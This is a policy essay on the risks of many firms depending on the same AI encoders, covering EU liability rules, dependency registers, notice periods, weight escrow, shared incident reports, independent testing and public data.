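Competition authorities have focused on cloud computing and on partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in March 2025 that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft hadn't moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. Two months earlier, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission had warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to get computing power. Neither inquiry dealt with customers' dependence on an embedding space.

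In October 2026, the European Commission was preparing to name Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms can treat their business customers. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the decision was still a draft. Easier switching between clouds would help a company that runs a downloaded encoder, because it could move the encoder to the new cloud. It would help a customer of a closed encoder much less, because that customer could move its stored vectors but would still need the old provider to embed every new query.

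### Who pays when the encoder was wrong?

If a delivery robot skids on a wet street and breaks somebody's leg, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) lets the injured person claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets the victim sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the robot. Any liable company may have to pay the full amount, and can then try to recover a share from the others. An encoder installed in the robot would probably count as a component. One accessed over the internet could count too, because the directive includes digital services that a product needs to function.

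The robot's maker could still have to pay all the compensation. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that published the encoder would normally owe nothing. A commercial provider might argue that the encoder was sound and the robot's maker should have added a wheel-slip sensor, or that nobody could have discovered the flaw with the knowledge available at the time. Zhang and colleagues add that responsibility may depend on whether the deployer used a world model outside the conditions in which it was tested, and whether the operator knew enough to override it. Courts can help victims by presuming a product defective when its complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

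The directive doesn't cover the delivery company's damaged robots or lost business, or an insurer's losses from setting the wrong prices. Both companies would have to rely on their contracts, and providers' terms often make the customer responsible for the results, as Google's notice for its embeddings does. It is even less certain whether the directive covers published vectors, because it doesn't treat information as a product. A court might see AlphaEarth's vectors as information about land, like a printed map, rather than as software. Either way, a farmer who lost a contract because of a mistaken forest map couldn't claim under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

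### HAI's proposals and the interests behind them

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford HAI have published the most detailed proposals for world models. They call for public funding for shared data, simulation environments and computing power. They also want safeguards to get stricter as a system gets closer to acting in the physical world, including independent evaluation, incident reporting, privacy protection and detailed records of each system's decisions. Finally, they want governments to learn to test what they buy.

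Nvidia and Google have given HAI money, and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs. HAI states that outside funders don't determine its conclusions. Public spending on computing power could still benefit Nvidia, which sells the chips, and free training data would help a young company like World Labs compete with firms that own fleets of robots. The proposals for independent testing are less convenient for these companies, so the brief is harder to dismiss as lobbying. The brief argues for its safeguards without measuring how well they work. The evidence for the measures below comes mostly from finance, text encoders and simple calculations.

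### Registers of who depends on which encoder

A register would address concentration, which nobody can currently measure. Each company would list the encoders it uses, their versions and the decisions that rely on them. Regulators can collect this kind of information, as they have under DORA. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began their search for critical suppliers with registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts.

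A register of contracts would miss the encoders that companies download for free and those hidden inside larger models. Companies could instead record a digital fingerprint of each block of a model's weights. A fine-tuned copy would still match the original on every block that the fine-tuning left unchanged. Fingerprinting wouldn't work for closed models, so their providers would have to disclose which models they had built on.

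A register would mean only some paperwork for most firms, since few use more than a handful of encoders. The greater danger is that attackers could use a complete register to choose which encoder to study. Regulators could keep company names confidential and publish only totals, such as how many hospitals use a given version. DORA's registers have helped regulators find shared suppliers, but this doesn't show that the registers have prevented any failures.

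### Fixed versions with a minimum notice period

Requiring providers to keep each version unchanged and announce its withdrawal well in advance would give customers time to re-embed their data and test the result. A company with 40 engineer-weeks of retraining and testing to do would need about nine engineers if it had one month's notice, the first deadline Google gave users of embedding-001. It would need two engineers with six months' notice and one with a year's.

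A legal minimum notice period would make providers keep old encoders running for customers who bring in little money. This seems affordable for small models, since Google Cloud still lists text-embedding-004 as available long after another Google service retired it. OpenAI already promises six months' notice for most models, so the rule would mainly affect providers that promise less. It would need a narrow exception for dangerous flaws, because providers could use a broad one to retire any model they no longer wanted to run.

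### Weights in escrow

A notice period doesn't help if the provider goes bankrupt. Software buyers have long dealt with this by having a third party hold a copy of the source code, an arrangement known as escrow. An escrow agent could also hold an encoder's weights and, if the provider stopped serving the encoder, either release the weights to customers or run the encoder for them. Customers could then keep searching their old vectors while they moved to a new encoder.

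The files are small. At two bytes per parameter, an encoder with a billion parameters takes up two gigabytes. The agent would also need the code that prepares the inputs, and should regularly check that its copy still produces the same vectors as the live service. Otherwise customers might discover when the provider goes bankrupt that the deposit was an older version.

Providers would worry that leaked weights could let competitors copy their work or help attackers design inputs that fool the encoder, so having the escrow agent run the encoder seems better than releasing the weights. Escrow also preserves any flaws in the encoder. If a provider withdraws an encoder because it contains a backdoor, an agent that automatically restores it would bring the backdoor back, so the contract has to let somebody block the release. There seems to be no published case of encoder escrow.

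### Shared incident reports

Pooling reports would help with errors that spread to many companies before anyone sees a pattern. A delivery firm with two unexplained slips a year takes two and a half years to collect five of them, while a register covering forty such firms would have five in about three weeks. But somebody has to notice what the five have in common, so each report needs to include the encoder and its version as well as the weather.

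Incident reporting in finance offers some encouragement. Banks must report serious technology failures under DORA, and the first annual summary attributed a third of them to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). No single bank could have worked out that figure from its own records. However, these reports cover failures of technology services. Wrong predictions often go unreported because people mistake them for bad luck or human error.

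Zhang and colleagues propose that machines keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, what state they inferred and what they did. Storing the inferred state can take a lot of space. An encoder that produces 327,680 numbers per image, at two bytes each and ten images a second, fills about 24 gigabytes an hour. With a frozen encoder, a company could instead save the compressed images and the encoder's version number, then recompute the vectors after an accident. This requires the old version to still exist, which is another reason for escrow.

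However, saving images of streets and homes creates a privacy problem. The same brief recommends that developers delete raw sensor data they no longer need after validating a simulator. A company that follows this advice too eagerly could delete the only evidence of why its robot fell. Keeping images for a few weeks, and longer only after an incident, would be a reasonable compromise.

### Independent tests of encoders

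Outside testers have already found important flaws, including the pictures that CLIP confuses and the hospital signatures in pathology encoders. Their methods give independent testing better support than most other safeguards have. Testing tools for world models are less mature. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for approving a world model for safety-critical uses, and they want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop shared methods.

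Finding a rare flaw by random testing takes many tests. If an encoder fails on a fraction *p* of streets, the chance of seeing no failure on *n* random streets is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a flaw that affects one street in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 streets for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If forty companies each ran this test, they would test 1.2 million streets in total, whereas one shared test would need only 30,000. A tester who deliberately picks wet streets, night scenes and unusual vehicles needs far fewer.

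A shared test has the same weakness as a shared encoder. If the tester leaves out rain, every company that relies on the test gets the same false reassurance. Developers may also train on a public test until their scores are no longer a good measure of performance. Zhang and colleagues want the people who choose the test conditions to be independent, as well as those who run the test. Buyers should still test the encoder on their own cases.

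### A fallback that somebody has tested

To handle outages and sudden withdrawals, a company needs a fallback that works without the encoder. Payments firms such as Form3, one of the companies in the British regime, run on several clouds at once, so any of the clouds can process the same payment. A second encoder can't take over in the same way without a complete second index.

Cheaper fallbacks give worse results but may be good enough for a few hours. A law firm can switch to keyword search, and a robot can stop at the side of the pavement. The best way to test a fallback is to turn off the encoder when demand is low. Testing is worthwhile because, as with Meta's Mosaic rankers, how heavily a system uses an encoder is a poor guide to how well it would work without it. Fallbacks don't help with silent errors, because nobody knows when to switch to them.

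### Requiring companies to use different encoders

Regulators already push for diversity in cloud computing. *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* (Alexander, 2026) reports that regulators and risk managers see concentration among technology suppliers as an obstacle to resilience. A similar rule for encoders would aim to stop companies from failing at the same time and place, but it could make each company's system less accurate.

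Suppose forty delivery companies all use the best encoder, which makes their robots misjudge the same 2% of streets. A regulator then moves twenty of the companies to the second-best encoder, which causes errors on 4% of streets. The average number of robots that fail per street rises from 0.8 to 1.2. But if the two encoders' errors are independent, the share of streets where all forty robots fail together falls from 2% to 0.08%. The change might be worthwhile if forty stranded robots can block an ambulance.

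If the second encoder fails on every street where the first fails, and on as many others, all forty still fail together on 2% of streets. The rule would have caused more accidents without preventing any of the worst ones. Since encoders from different companies can be closely related, a rule that only counts suppliers could easily do this. Regulators would have to measure how often the encoders fail on the same cases, and few such measurements exist.

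The case for a requirement is strongest where one system controls most people's access to something important. Jain and colleagues would prioritize these severe bottlenecks. For example, a narrow rule could guarantee that applicants rejected by a widely used hiring model get a separate assessment that doesn't use the same vectors. Employers would lose some of the time they had saved, but they wouldn't have to adopt a less accurate encoder for all other applicants.

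### Public data and public models

Public funding addresses the shortage of data about actions and their results, which favours large companies. Zhang and colleagues want federally funded US research to build shared pools of robot trajectories and records from remotely operated machines, with the National Science Foundation coordinating the work. The money would probably achieve more for simple robot-arm tasks than for driving or warehouse work. Satellite mapping is the best precedent. European and American agencies publish their images for free, and a non-profit institute and a university team have used them to build alternatives to AlphaEarth.

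A shared pool of training data could make developers' systems err in more similar ways if they all trained on nothing else. It could also include rare cases that individual companies would miss, such as riders of hand-powered tricycles. Funders can get more of this benefit by paying for data from many places and unusual cases, and by encouraging developers to add their own data.

A public encoder carries more risk than public data. Governments could publish its weights so that no company could withdraw it or raise its price. But like any other provider of open weights, they couldn't recall the copies or be sure whom to warn if a serious flaw turned up. A register of users would help, but it would remove some of the freedom that makes open weights attractive. If the public encoder were free and officially approved, most companies might choose it, and its mistakes would reach more systems than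 any commercial provider's do today. A budget cut could also end its updates for everyone. Paying two independent teams to build encoders from different data would cost more, but it would give users an alternative.
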